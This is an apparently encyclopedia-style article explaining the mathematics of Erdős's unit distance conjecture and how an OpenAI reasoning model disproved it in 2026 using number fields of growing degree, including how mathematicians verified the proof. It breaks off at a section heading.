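# The AI disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture (May 2026)

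## The unit distance problem and what was believed about it

On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its unreleased AI models had disproved a conjecture in geometry that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946. The conjecture concerns how often a single distance can occur among n points in the plane, and most mathematicians who knew it believed it was true. Outside mathematicians checked the proof, and Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) gave a shorter version in a companion paper, *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*.

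### The problem

The unit distance problem asks how many pairs of points can be exactly 1 apart when n points are placed in the plane. The maximum over all arrangements is written u(n). Any other fixed distance would give the same maximum, because an arrangement can be rescaled. Three points can form an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1, so u(3) = 3. Four points can form a rhombus made of two such triangles, in which five of the six pairs are at distance 1. No arrangement in the plane makes all six distances equal, so u(4) = 5. Nobody has a formula for large n, where the question is how fast u(n) grows.

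Mathematicians describe that growth by an exponent, the power of n in a bound on u(n). An exponent of 2 would mean that a fixed share of all pairs can be at distance 1, and an exponent of 1 would mean that u(n) grows roughly in proportion to n. The notation O(n^(4/3)) means "at most a constant times n^(4/3)". The symbol o(1) stands for a quantity that tends to 0 as n grows, so the bound u(n) ≤ n^(1+o(1)) means that for every fixed ε > 0, u(n) is below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough.

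It is easy to make the number of unit distances grow in proportion to n. Points in a row, each 1 from the next, give n − 1 pairs. A square grid with spacing 1 gives about 2n, because nearly every point has one neighbour to its right and one above it, and a grid of equilateral triangles gives about 3n. In all three arrangements, 1 is the smallest distance between points. Erdős proved in his 1946 paper, *On Sets of Distances of n Points*, that the smallest distance in a set of n points occurs at most 3n − 6 times, because lines joining the closest pairs never cross and a network without crossings has at most 3n − 6 links. Any set with many more unit distances than 3n must therefore contain points much closer together than 1.

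### Erdős's grid

The same paper gives a construction in which the number of unit distances grows faster than any fixed multiple of n. Erdős took a square grid, counted the pairs of points at some longer distance √m, and shrank the grid until √m became 1.

Two grid points differ by a vector (a, b) of whole numbers. By Pythagoras, their distance is √(a² + b²), so they are √m apart exactly when a² + b² = m. If m is a sum of two squares in many ways, every grid point not too near the edge has many other grid points at distance √m.

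The number 1105 = 5 × 13 × 17 is a sum of two squares in four ways, ignoring order and sign: 4² + 33², 9² + 32², 12² + 31² and 23² + 24². Swapping the two numbers and changing signs turns each of these into eight vectors, for 32 in all. In a 200 × 200 grid of n = 40,000 points with spacing 1, a vector (a, b) fits in (200 − |a|)(200 − |b|) positions. Adding these counts over the 32 vectors, and halving the total because each pair is counted once in each direction, gives 510,976 pairs at distance √1105, or about 12.8n, compared with only 79,600 pairs at distance 1. Dividing every coordinate by √1105 puts the 510,976 pairs at distance 1.

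The number 32 can be explained using the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi in which a and b are integers and i is the square root of −1. The grid point (a, b) corresponds to a + bi, and a² + b² is the product (a + bi)(a − bi). Primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4 can be factored in this larger number system: 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i), 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i) and 17 = (4 + i)(4 − i). Primes that leave remainder 3, such as 7 and 11, stay prime and are of no use here. Multiplying one factor from each of the three pairs gives a vector of length √1105. For example, (2 + i)(3 + 2i)(4 + i) is 9 + 32i, and changing the last factor to 4 − i gives 23 + 24i. The two choices in each pair give eight products, and multiplying each by 1, i, −1 and −i gives 32 vectors.

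A product of k different primes of this kind gives 4·2^k vectors, so each further prime doubles their number but also makes them longer. The next suitable prime is 29, and 1105 × 29 = 32,045 has 64 vectors of length about 179. In the 200 × 200 grid, such a vector fits, on average, at only about one in nine starting points, and the count of pairs drops to 148,176. Adding primes increases the count only in a larger grid, and the growth rate depends on how many primes can be used before the vectors become too long for a grid of n points.

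*A proof of Erdős's lower bound for unit distances*, a write-up by ChatGPT, gives the calculation. If m is at most n/100, no vector is longer than a tenth of the grid's side, so each fits in at least 81 per cent of positions. The proof takes m to be the product of the first k suitable primes. The i-th of these primes is of order i·log i, so log m is of order k·log k, and k can be a small constant times log n / log log n without m exceeding n/100. Each prime doubles the count, so together they multiply it by 2^k, which is n^(c/log log n) for some constant c > 0. The total is therefore at least n^(1+c/log log n).

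The extra term c/log log n tends to 0 because suitable primes keep getting larger, so each doubling multiplies m by more than the last. But the term shrinks very slowly. With c = 1, the exponent is still about 1.18 when n is 10^100 and about 1.13 when n is 10^1000, so counting distances in actual point sets could hardly distinguish this growth from a fixed power of n. The 2026 construction gets a fixed power by replacing the Gaussian integers with ever larger number systems, in which a fixed set of primes keeps yielding new factors.

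### Upper bounds

In the other direction, Erdős proved in 1946 that u(n) is less than n^(3/2). His argument uses the fact that two different circles of the same radius meet in at most two points. If two points at distance 1 are called partners, then any two points p and q have at most two partners in common, because each common partner lies on the unit circles around both p and q. Suppose every point has d partners. Then there are n·d(d − 1)/2 ways to choose a point together with two of its partners. Each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs of points can be the two chosen partners at most twice, so d(d − 1) is at most 2(n − 1), and d is at most about √(2n). The number of unit distances is nd/2, which is therefore at most about 0.71·n^(3/2). If some points have more partners than others, the same number of unit distances gives more choices, so the bound still holds.

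The argument depends on the points lying in a plane. In four dimensions, two circles of radius 1/√2 can share a centre and lie in perpendicular planes, so that every point of one is at distance 1 from every point of the other. Placing half of the n points on each circle gives n²/4 unit distances.

Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter lowered the exponent in the planar upper bound from 3/2 to 4/3 in 1984, and László Székely later found a short proof. It starts with a unit circle around each of the n points. Two points at unit distance lie on each other's circles, so if there are U unit distances, the points divide the circles into about 2U arcs. The points and arcs form a network, with the points as nodes and the arcs as links. Two unit circles cross at most twice, so the drawing has at most n(n − 1) crossings. By the crossing lemma, any drawing of a network with n nodes and e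 links has at least e³/(64n²) crossings if e is at least 4n. Therefore e³ is at most about 64n⁴, so e, and with it U, is O(n^(4/3)). Some pairs of points may be joined by two arcs, but discarding the duplicates changes the bound only by a constant factor.

Later work improved only the constant in this upper bound, according to OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances*, the human-edited account of the model's proof. One obstacle to a better bound is that Székely's argument uses little about circles. A norm is a rule for measuring length, and its "unit circle" can be any closed convex curve that is symmetric about its centre. Székely's argument works for every such curve without straight segments, and Pavel Valtr constructed one for which some sets of n points have on the order of n^(4/3) unit distances. A proof of a smaller exponent for ordinary distance would therefore have to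 use some property of the true circle that Valtr's curve lacks.

### The conjecture and the prize

Erdős thought the grid was close to the best possible, and he stated this belief in two forms. The weaker is u(n) ≤ n^(1+o(1)). The stronger is u(n) ≤ n^(1+C/log log n) for some constant C, which is the grid's growth rate apart from the value of the constant. The stronger form implies the weaker, so point sets that violate the weaker form refute both. The model found such sets, which show that for some fixed δ > 0, u(n) ≥ n^(1+δ) for infinitely many n.

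Erdős's 1946 paper contains only the weaker form of the conjecture, introduced with the words "It seems likely". But in *Some of my Favourite Problems in Number Theory, Combinatorics, and Geometry* (1995), he wrote that he had conjectured the stronger form in 1946, and OpenAI's paper gives the same attribution. The disproof covers both forms.

Erdős attached cash prizes to many of his problems, and the sums are a rough guide to how hard he thought they were. He first offered $25 for showing that u(n) grows more slowly than n^(3/2), which Szemerédi did in the early 1970s. In a New Zealand lecture of May 1982, printed as *Combinatorial Problems in Geometry* (1983), he offered $250 for the weaker form of the conjecture and called it "nowhere in sight". He told the same audience that the price of a problem slowly rises if it stays unsolved for long, and that inflation had only a little to do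 with it. In a survey from the same period, *Some of My Favourite Problems Which Recently Have Been Solved* (1982), he offered $300 for a proof or disproof of the stronger form and said he would already pay for a proof of the weaker one.

Erdős later raised the sum to $500. He made this offer in print as early as 1985, in *Some of my old and new problems in elementary number theory*, though Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, writes in the companion paper that it seems to have first appeared in 1995. The $500 offer was also for a proof or a disproof, so the model's result meets its terms.

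### Why most experts believed it

The simplest reason to believe the conjecture was that in eighty years nobody had found point sets whose number of unit distances grew faster than that of the 1946 grid. Noga Alon, a combinatorialist at Princeton and another author of the companion paper, thinks it fair to say that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem, along with many from other fields. The strength of this evidence depended on how hard people had looked for a counterexample, and Bloom thinks most of the effort went into trying to prove the conjecture.

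A second reason came from a related problem in the same 1946 paper, the distinct distances problem, which asks for the smallest number of different distances that n points in the plane can determine. The square grid is again the best example known. Its squared distances are all sums of two squares, which are scarce enough that the grid has only on the order of n/√(log n) different distances. Erdős came to believe that no set does essentially better, though Gasarch (2026), in *Two Erdős Problems on Points in the Plane and AI*, notes that later papers wrongly trace this conjecture to 1946.

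Progress on the distinct distances problem was steady. Erdős proved a lower bound of order √n, which Leo Moser raised to n^(2/3) and Fan Chung to n^(5/7). After further improvements, Larry Guth and Nets Katz proved a bound of order n/log n, which is within a factor of √(log n) of the number of distances in the grid.

The unit distance conjecture implies a slightly weakened version of the distinct distances conjecture. A set of n points has n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If these pairs have only D different distances, then some distance occurs at least n(n − 1)/(2D) times, and rescaling the set turns that distance into 1. So if no distance could occur more than n^(1+o(1)) times, every set would have at least n^(1−o(1)) different distances. Guth and Katz had proved this weakened version. The mathematician Timothy Gowers admits in the companion paper that he found this story too convincing. The consequence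 had turned out to be true and the unit distance conjecture had no obvious counterexample, so it seemed likely that the conjecture would be proved too.

The inference was weak because an upper bound on unit distances implies a lower bound on the number of different distances, but not the reverse. If one distance occurs n^(1+δ) times for a small δ, it still accounts for a vanishing share of the roughly n²/2 pairs, and the remaining pairs can have almost n different distances. Guth and Katz's proof also did not rely on a bound for unit distances. Dividing the number of pairs by the best bound on u(n), which is about n^(4/3), gives only about n^(2/3) different distances, no better than Moser's earlier result.

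The third piece of evidence came from other ways of measuring length. Under every norm on the plane, n points can have about ½·n·log₂ n unit distances, by a construction that needs no number theory. It starts with k random vectors of length 1 and takes the 2^k points that are sums of some of them. Two points whose sums differ by a single vector are 1 apart, so with n = 2^k there are k·2^(k−1) such pairs. In 2011 Jiří Matoušek proved that most norms on the plane allow only O(n log n log log n) unit distances. Alon, Bucić and Sauermann (2023), in *Unit and distinct distances in typical norms*, lowered the bound to n·log₂ n. "Most" here means that the exceptions form a meagre set, a countable union of nowhere dense sets in the space of all norms. For most norms in this sense, the analogue of Erdős's conjecture is true, and the proven bound is stronger than the conjecture requires. OpenAI's paper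 includes these theorems in the evidence for Erdős's conjecture.

But mathematicians already knew that ordinary distance was one of the exceptions. Erdős's grid has n^(1+c/log log n) unit distances, which for large n is more than n·log₂ n. Alon, Bucić and Sauermann also proved in the same paper that under a typical norm, any n points determine almost n different distances, whereas the grid determines far fewer under ordinary distance.

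Their proof also suggests why ordinary distance differs from a typical norm. If n points in the plane have more than n·log₂ n unit distances, then among the unit vectors that join them there are some ℓ vectors whose linear combinations with rational coefficients include more than 2ℓ of the unit vectors. This does not happen in a typical norm, but examples are easy to find with ordinary distance. There are 32 vectors of length √1105 with integer coordinates, and any two of them that are not parallel give the other 30 as rational combinations.

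## How the model was given the problem and what it produced

OpenAI's researchers gave a new model a selection of Erdős's problems to find the upper limit of its ability. The unit distance problem was among them, but the researchers had not singled it out. Erdős's problems suit such a test because they are precisely stated, many are still open, and Bloom's website lists them in one place. Lijie Chen and Hongxun Wu, who both came to OpenAI from theoretical computer science, started the runs. They and their colleague Alexander Wei tell the story in OpenAI's podcast episode *How a reasoning model cracked an 80-year-old math problem*.

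Chen and Wu were testing two internal models at the time, and both researchers saw correct solutions. In its paper, OpenAI attributes the published answer to a single internal model but does not say which of the two. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, published the day after the announcement, dates the run to about two weeks earlier. That fits the reference list of Alon and colleagues, which records a visit to Bloom's website on May 9.

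### The prompt

An AI system wrote the prompt, which OpenAI reprints in full. The prompt defines the number of unit distances and includes an instruction to resolve the problem "completely". The problem is the stronger form of the conjecture, that u(n) ≤ n^(1+C/log log n) for some constant C. An acceptable answer is either a proof that constants C and N exist for which the bound holds for every set of at least N points, or a proof that no such constants exist. The second kind of proof requires finding, for every C and N, a set of at least N points that exceeds the bound.

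The last paragraph of the prompt rules out partial progress, including an upper bound with an exponent below 4/3, special cases, computer checks of finitely many cases, and heuristic evidence. OpenAI says in its paper that this is not a judgement of mathematical value, since any exponent below 4/3 would be a major advance on the 1984 bound. Wu says on the podcast that asking for everything at once can also work better. When he split a problem into smaller ones for a model, the results were sometimes worse than when he asked the whole question, because he had not split it in the best way.

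The prompt does not mention number theory or hint at which answer is right, so the model had to decide for itself to look for a counterexample. Gowers argues in the companion paper that even the advice to look for one would have been valuable to a mathematician, because almost everyone believed the conjecture.

The model also proved more than the prompt required, since its answer refutes both the stronger and weaker forms of the conjecture. A set with n^(1+1/√(log log n)) unit distances would have been enough to refute the stronger form, because for large n this exceeds n^(1+C/log log n) for any constant C. It would not have refuted the weaker form, because the extra term in its exponent still tends to 0.

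As in an ordinary ChatGPT session, the model could open websites and write and run Python code, though one of the researchers on the podcast does not think it wrote any for this problem. When it went online, it first looked up "unit" in the Cambridge dictionary. Web access matters for judging the result because much of the number theory in the answer was already in print, and OpenAI's paper does not list the pages the model opened.

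### The answer and its first readers

The model returned a proof of about three pages, which OpenAI reprints word for word. The proof has no introduction or list of references, and some set brackets are missing. It starts from the Golod–Shafarevich argument, a standard tool of number theory, then gives a construction that replaces Erdős's Gaussian integers with number systems of ever higher degree. It shows that a suitable δ exists but does not calculate one. It ends by returning to the wording of the prompt, showing that for any C and N, some set of at least N points breaks the proposed bound.

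According to Alon and colleagues, the model generated the mathematics "in one shot", meaning that a single response contained the whole proof and nobody corrected or steered the model along the way. The model may still have failed in earlier attempts.

An AI grading pipeline assessed the answer first, and OpenAI's staff began to study it only after the pipeline indicated high confidence that the proof was correct. A filter like this is hard to avoid when a model attempts many research problems, because a wrong proof can look convincing and take an expert hours to refute. But OpenAI's paper does not explain how the pipeline works or how often it passes a faulty proof, so a high rating is weak evidence by itself.

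Chen and Wu then took the answer to Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, two mathematicians at OpenAI. A colleague recalls on the podcast that Sawhney first said it was definitely wrong, but the colleague suspected he had spent only five or ten minutes on it. Sawhney later gave it a 50 per cent chance of being right. After about a day he and Sellke had still found no mistake, and they became more convinced. They asked Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who knew the relevant number theory, to check the proof, and OpenAI also contacted other outside mathematicians.

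Before the proof went to the outside mathematicians, OpenAI's staff improved its exposition with Codex, the company's coding agent. In the companion paper, "AI proof" means this edited version. Arul Shankar, a number theorist who co-wrote that paper, found the proof "quite well written up", presumably referring to the edited version rather than the three terse pages the model produced. OpenAI's paper is a further version, in which people added references and explanations and rearranged the proofs.

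Some published accounts are inaccurate or out of date. Scientific American reported that outside experts had seen only an edited version of the model's reasoning, not the original output. OpenAI did release the reasoning only in edited form, but anyone can now read the original answer in OpenAI's paper. In *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson credits the run to Chen alone, but Chen and Wu share the credit on the podcast. He names the model as GPT-5.5 Pro, whereas OpenAI describes it as an internal model that it had not released. He also gives the δ in the model's proof as about 10^−38, a figure that comes from the simplified proof in the companion paper.

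### What OpenAI has said about the model

OpenAI's announcement describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning model. The company says it did not train the model specifically for mathematics, aim it at the unit distance problem, or use a scaffold to search through proof strategies. A scaffold is a program around a model that, for example, makes it generate many candidate proofs, compare them and revise the best. Wei says he and his colleagues had also been using the model for programming, in place of the one then available in Codex.

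A general-purpose model can still be trained heavily on mathematics, and Wei had earlier worked on the OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Although it had no scaffold, the model tried and discarded many strategies within one long response.

The paper, the announcement and the podcast do not give the model's name, its size or the cost of the run. They also do not say how many problems were in the collection, how many of them the model failed to solve, or how many attempts it made at this one. These omissions make it hard to judge how often such a model succeeds, though they do not affect whether the proof is correct. Melanie Matchett Wood, a number theorist at Harvard, points out in the companion paper that the result does not show the times an AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. Aaronson makes a similar point about selection and guesses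 that the model failed on hundreds of other problems.

### The chain of thought

Before giving its final answer, a reasoning model writes a chain of thought, a long text in which it tries out ideas and checks them. OpenAI released an edited version of the chain of thought that led to the proof. The company calls this version abridged, while *The Verification Problem* (Korbonits, 2026) describes it as rewritten.

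南 (2026) reports in *OpenAI模型推翻80年的数学经典猜想，引发学界震动* that even the abridged version has more than 75,000 words. A post collected on TraeAI's *平面单位距离问题* page says it is 125 pages long, which would mean 600 words per page. Some reports mistook this for the length of the proof. Noqta's *OpenAI Reasoning Model Disproves 80-Year-Old Erdős Math Conjecture* (2026) refers to a "125-page proof", and Nolan makes the same mistake in *OpenAI Just Disproved an 80-Year Erdős Conjecture*. The model's proof is about three pages long, and OpenAI's whole paper, including the appendix and references, is fewer than 20 pages.

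According to Shankar, "a significant majority" of the chain of thought is about building a counterexample. Shankar sees this as a sign of some mixture of good intuition, willingness to try long shots and a preference for constructions. The prompt may also have contributed. It excluded partial results, and no known method came close to proving the conjecture, so a counterexample was the more promising way to meet the prompt's requirements.

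Alon and colleagues quote a passage in which the model gave a general reason for looking at number fields, which are finite extensions of the rational numbers, such as the numbers a + bi with a and b rational. Two points are 1 apart exactly when their coordinates satisfy a certain polynomial equation. If a system of such equations has a solution, it has one whose coordinates are algebraic numbers, meaning that each solves a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. So for every n, some best possible arrangement of n points has algebraic coordinates, but the polynomials may need an enormous degree. The model wrote that the high degree could be a source of counterexamples as well as a nuisance, and that number fields "deserve a closer look."

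Many of its attempts failed. Korbonits reports that the model tried sums of unit vectors, the construction that works under every norm, and noted that this gives only about n·log n unit distances. It also tried powers of (3 + 4i)/5, which all have length 1 because 3² + 4² = 5². But these powers all come from the single prime 5. When one prime is used k times, the number of unit vectors is roughly proportional to k, whereas k different primes in Erdős's grid give 4·2^k.

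Another attempt used units, which are the integers of a number field whose inverses are also integers of that field. Many fields have infinitely many units, so they seemed to offer an unlimited supply of vectors. But the model was considering CM fields, where complex conjugation acts much as it does on the numbers a + bi. In these fields, the only units of length 1 are roots of unity, such as i and −1, and each field has only finitely many. Korbonits notes that the model gave a mathematical reason for dropping each idea.

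The turning point is a paragraph that begins "Suppose optimistically that". In it, the model assumes that there is a CM field of high degree in which one fixed prime splits completely, meaning that it breaks into as many factors as the degree allows, and that each factor corresponds to an actual number in the field. In the Gaussian integers, the prime 5 has two factors, which gives one choice between them. A prime that splits completely in a CM field of degree 2f gives f such choices, so a single small prime could supply about 2^f vectors.

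The model called this construction "frightening" and immediately compared it with the proven upper bound of order n^(4/3), which no correct construction can exceed. Shankar observes that the model had moved quickly from idea to idea until this point, then worked methodically towards the proof. The final answer does not need the second supposition. It still works when the factors do not correspond to numbers in the field, though with fewer choices.

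Korbonits considers the chain of thought hard to fake. But OpenAI shortened and rewrote it, so a striking phrase may be an editor's, and Shankar's "significant majority" is a share of only the text that remained after the cuts. Gowers suggests that a lot of additional thinking might lie behind each step in the text, a doubt that would apply even to an unedited version. The text also records only one successful run, so readers can't tell from it what the unsuccessful ones looked like.

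Readers can still check the mathematical reasons that the model gave for rejecting an idea, and the text helps explain some choices in the final answer. For example, the answer uses a chain of number fields whose degrees grow by powers of 3, although powers of 2 would have made the notation slightly simpler. The companion paper gives no definite reason for this choice, but it points to a line in the chain of thought about "nuisances" that arise with 2 and disappear with 3. Victor Wang, who co-wrote the companion paper, thinks the text probably shows that the model used papers by the number theorists Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna, which its answer does not cite.

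### How often models find the disproof

Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses while answering, rather than during training. For a reasoning model, it depends mainly on how long the chain of thought can get. After verifying the proof, OpenAI ran its models on the problem again with varying amounts of test-time compute and published a chart of the success rates. The success rate rose with more compute, and one of the researchers says on the podcast that with a lot of time the model gets "almost 50%" correct. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* also reads the chart as showing success about half the time at the largest budget of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

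If half of all runs at the largest budget succeed, four independent runs have a 94 per cent chance of producing at least one correct proof, so at that budget the disproof was not a fluke. OpenAI publicised this problem because a model had solved it, but the success rate comes from later runs, so a lucky first attempt would not have inflated it. The rate applies only to this problem and could be far lower on the rest of the collection. Understanding AI points out that OpenAI could have run the problem many times before the first success. With a smaller budget and a success rate of, say, 5 per cent, it would have needed 20 runs on average.

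Soon after the announcement, Xiao Ma, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Michigan, found that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had already released, could also disprove the conjecture after a small hint. This task was easier than the original because the person writing the hint already knew that the conjecture was false and what kind of counterexample to look for.

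## The idea: number fields of growing degree

The model's counterexample replaces the Gaussian integers behind Erdős's grid with number systems of higher and higher degree. Explaining why this helps, and why number theorists had little reason to expect it, requires some terms from algebraic number theory.

### Number fields and their embeddings

A number field consists of the rational numbers, written Q, together with one or more solutions of polynomial equations and everything that arithmetic can make from them. For rational a, b, c and d, Q(i) contains the numbers a + bi, Q(√2) contains the numbers a + b√2, and Q(i, √2) contains the numbers a + bi + c√2 + di√2. The degree of a number field is the number of rational coordinates used to write each element, so these three fields have degrees 2, 2 and 4.

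Every number field has its own integers, the elements that solve a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients and leading coefficient 1. In Q(i) they are the Gaussian integers. In Q(√5) they include (1 + √5)/2, despite its denominator, because it solves x² − x − 1 = 0.

Both √2 and −√2 have square 2, so replacing one by the other throughout Q(√2) keeps every sum and product correct, though it can change the size of the numbers. An embedding is a way of reading the elements of a field as complex numbers that preserves sums and products, and a number field has as many embeddings as its degree. Q(√2) has degree 2, and its two embeddings send 1 + √2 to about 2.41 and about −0.41.

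Placing the points in the plane takes only one embedding, but the proof has to control sizes under all of them. For example, the algebraic integer 29√2 − 41 is about 0.012 under one embedding of Q(√2) and about −82 under the other. Its powers get arbitrarily close to 0 under the first embedding, so any interval around 0 contains infinitely many integers of the field, but only finitely many have absolute value below a given bound under both embeddings.

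A field is totally real if all its embeddings give real numbers. Q(√2) is totally real, but Q(∛2) is not, because two of the three cube roots of 2 are not real. The model's proof starts with a totally real field L of degree f and adds i. The resulting field, K = L(i), has degree 2f and is a CM field (short for "complex multiplication").

Elements of K have the form a + bi with a and b in L, and each has a conjugate a − bi. Since a and b stay real under every embedding, this operation agrees with complex conjugation. So if an element times its conjugate equals 1, the element has absolute value 1 under all 2f embeddings. In Q(i, √2), for example, (1 + 2i√2)/3 has absolute value 1, and it still does if the sign of √2 is changed. Some other fields lack this property. In the field generated by a root of x⁴ − x³ − x² − x + 1, that root has absolute value 1 under two embeddings, but the other two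 send it to about 1.72 and 0.58.

### Primes, ideals and the class number

How a prime factors depends on the field. The prime 17 factors as (4 + i)(4 − i) in Q(i) and as (5 + 2√2)(5 − 2√2) in Q(√2). The field Q(i, √2) contains both of these fields and has degree four. In it, 17 has four distinct prime factors, as many as the degree, so it splits completely. The prime 5 does not split completely there because it has only two.

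Numbers do not always factor uniquely. In Q(√−5), 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these four factors can be factored further. Number theorists restore unique factorization by working with ideals. An ideal is a set of integers of the field that contains the sum of any two members and the product of any member with any integer of the field. For example, the multiples of 2 + i form an ideal in the Gaussian integers. In Q(√−5), the sums of a multiple of 3 and a multiple of 1 + √−5 form an ideal P that is not the set of multiples of any single number. If it were, that number a + b√−5 would satisfy a² + 5b² = 3, which has no whole-number solution. Multiplying P by its conjugate gives exactly the multiples of 3, so 3 splits into two prime ideals even though it cannot be factored further among the integers of Q(√−5).

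Two ideals belong to the same class if multiplying one by some element of the field gives the other, and the class number is the number of classes. Q(i) has class number 1, so every ideal consists of the multiples of one number. Q(√−5) has class number 2. There, P and its conjugate belong to the same class, because multiplying one by (2 − √−5)/3, which has absolute value 1, gives the other. So a split prime can supply a number of absolute value 1 even when its factors are not numbers, if those factors are ideals in the same class. Two ideals are less likely to share a class when the class number is large.

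The discriminant measures how sparse the integers of a field are. In Q(√2), the two embeddings together send each integer a + b√2 to the point (a + b√2, a − b√2). These points form a lattice, a regular grid whose cells have area 2√2, and the discriminant is the square of that area, 8. For fields with complex embeddings, the definition includes a correcting factor, and the absolute discriminant of Q(i) is 4. To compare fields of different degrees, number theorists use the root discriminant, which is the absolute discriminant raised to the power 1/degree. It is 2 for Q(i) and about 2.83 for Q(√2).

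The root discriminant also limits the class number. OpenAI uses a theorem of Hermann Minkowski to show that if the root discriminants of a sequence of fields K = L(i) stay below a fixed value, then there is a constant H such that the class number of each K is at most H^f.

### Erdős's grid as the case Q(i)

In Erdős's construction, L is Q and K is Q(i). There are 32 Gaussian integers of length √1105, and one of them is 23 + 24i. Dividing the whole grid by 23 + 24i rotates and shrinks it so that the length √1105 becomes 1, and the 32 vectors become 32 elements of Q(i) with absolute value 1. For instance, 9 + 32i becomes (15 + 8i)/17, which equals (4 + i)/(4 − i), a prime factor of 17 divided by its conjugate.

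The construction can be carried out in any CM field K = L(i). Each prime ideal of L that splits in K factors into a pair of conjugate prime ideals, and choosing one ideal from each pair gives many products of the same length. The points are the integers of K whose absolute value is below some bound in every embedding. Erdős used increasingly large grids and more and more primes, so the natural generalization is to fix one field K and do the same there.

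### Why another fixed field gives nothing new

In the companion paper by Alon and colleagues, the Princeton mathematician Will Sawin calculates what happens, using the norm of a prime ideal, which is the number of possible remainders on division by it. In Q(i), the factors of 5 have norm 5, while 3, which stays prime, has norm 9. The number of points that the construction requires is proportional to the product of the norms, so factors of smaller norm require fewer points. The best choice is therefore to use every prime ideal of L that splits in K and has norm below some bound X.

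By the prime number theorem for prime ideals, L has about X/log X prime ideals of norm below X, whatever L is. About half of them split in K. Each of these gives a choice between two factors, so there are about 2^(X/(2 log X)) vectors of the same length, up to a constant factor from the class number. The product of the norms of the split primes is about e^(X/2). (The companion paper has e^X, which would halve the constant in the result but not change its form.) So log n is about X/2, log X is about log log n, and the number of vectors is about n^(log 2/log log n). This is Erdős's bound again, and it does not depend on the degree or discriminant of the field.

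For example, Q(√2) has 25 prime ideals of norm below 100, and there are also 25 ordinary primes below 100. Of those primes, 11 split and give two prime ideals each, which makes 22. The primes 3 and 5 do not split and give ideals of norm 9 and 25, and the prime 2 gives one more ideal. The remaining primes give ideals of norm above 100. The exact match is luck, but in the long run the gains from primes that split always balance the losses from primes that do not.

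Sawin also considers whether the smaller terms in the prime number theorem could favour some fields. The largest of these terms, of order √X, rise and fall as X grows, so each field does slightly better for some X and slightly worse for others. These terms also outweigh the effect of the class number. So a mathematician who tried this generalization would have found no sign that the choice of field mattered, and no reason to try a sequence of fields.

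The model reached the same obstacle. OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem* tests the degree-4 field containing the fifth roots of unity. It finds that s primes give 2^s vectors while log n is of order s·log s, just as in the grid, and notes that "Degree has not helped yet." It then considers what would happen if one prime split into many factors.

### Fixed primes and growing degree

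For a fixed field, the prime number theorem for ideals is accurate only once X is large enough, and how large depends on the field. For smaller X, a field of high degree can have far more prime ideals of norm up to X than X/log X. If 17 splits completely in a field L of degree 1000, then L has 1000 prime ideals of norm 17, whereas X/log X is only about 6 when X is 18. Sawin (2026) writes in *An Explicit Lower Bound for the Unit Distance Problem* that the possible gain comes from this surplus, and that it requires L to have many more small primes that split in K than Q has small primes that split in Q(i).

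To use the surplus, the model fixed a finite set of primes and a size bound, so the number of points grows only because the field changes. In the companion paper, Shankar describes this as two departures from Erdős's proof. The first is to fix the primes and vary the field, which is common in arithmetic statistics, where researchers count the fields in which a given prime splits. The second is to let the degree of the fields grow, which is much less common, especially for problems in a space of fixed dimension.

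Varying the field is not enough if the degree stays bounded. A set of t primes gives at most tf conjugate pairs in K and so at most about 2^(tf) choices. If t is fixed and f is bounded, the number of choices is also bounded, and the construction yields only a constant multiple of n unit distances. Jacob Tsimerman, who also co-wrote the companion paper, had earlier looked for a counterexample among fields of bounded degree and found none.

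The mathematician Terence Tao compares the two approaches with a rough calculation in *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026). Suppose that t primes, all of size about T, split completely in K. They give 2^(tf) vectors of the same length, and the number of points n is about T^(tf). The number of vectors is therefore about n^(log 2/log T). If the degree is fixed, n can grow only if t does. Then T must grow too, and log T is about log log n, so the extra exponent log 2/log T shrinks to 0. If the primes are fixed, T is constant and n grows only because f does, so the extra exponent does not shrink.

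This calculation gives too many unit distances. With the single prime 5 it would give about n^1.43, more than the proven upper bound of order n^(4/3). The model reached the same contradiction with the prime 2, which would give on the order of n² unit distances. According to OpenAI's rewritten text, the model concluded that the calculation had to be missing a loss that came from the sizes of the numbers under the various embeddings, and that a bounded root discriminant might keep this loss under control.

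In a fixed field, the class number and the discriminant are constants that stop mattering as n grows. When the degree grows, the gain grows exponentially in f, but the class number and the discriminant can also grow exponentially or faster. Suppose the root discriminant stays bounded, so that K has at most H^f ideal classes. The 2^(tf) choices give 2^(tf) ideals, so some class contains at least (2^t/H)^f of them. If H were 500, ten primes would be enough, because 2^10/500 is slightly more than 2, so some class would contain more than 2^f ideals. As long as the primes and the size bound stay fixed, the number of points n is at most exponential in f. A quantity that grows exponentially in f is then at least a fixed positive power of n, which is what a counterexample to the weaker form of Erdős's conjecture requires.

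Obvious sequences of fields do not have bounded root discriminants. The following table shows one such sequence, formed by starting with Q(i) and adjoining the square roots of 5, 13 and 17 in turn.

| Field | Degree | Root discriminant | Smallest prime that splits completely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q(i) | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Q(i, √5) | 4 | 4.5 | 29 |
| Q(i, √5, √13) | 8 | 16.1 | 29 |
| Q(i, √5, √13, √17) | 16 | 66.5 | 101 |

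Fields of this kind still improve on the grid. Tao shows that they give n^(1+c/log log log n) unit distances if the number of primes grows with the degree fast enough to outweigh the discriminant. This refutes the stronger form of Erdős's conjecture but not the weaker. The bound developed from a later construction by Mythos, an AI model made by Anthropic. According to Anthropic, that construction also uses fields of large degree, but it gets its unit vectors from units instead of split primes.

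### The proof in three steps

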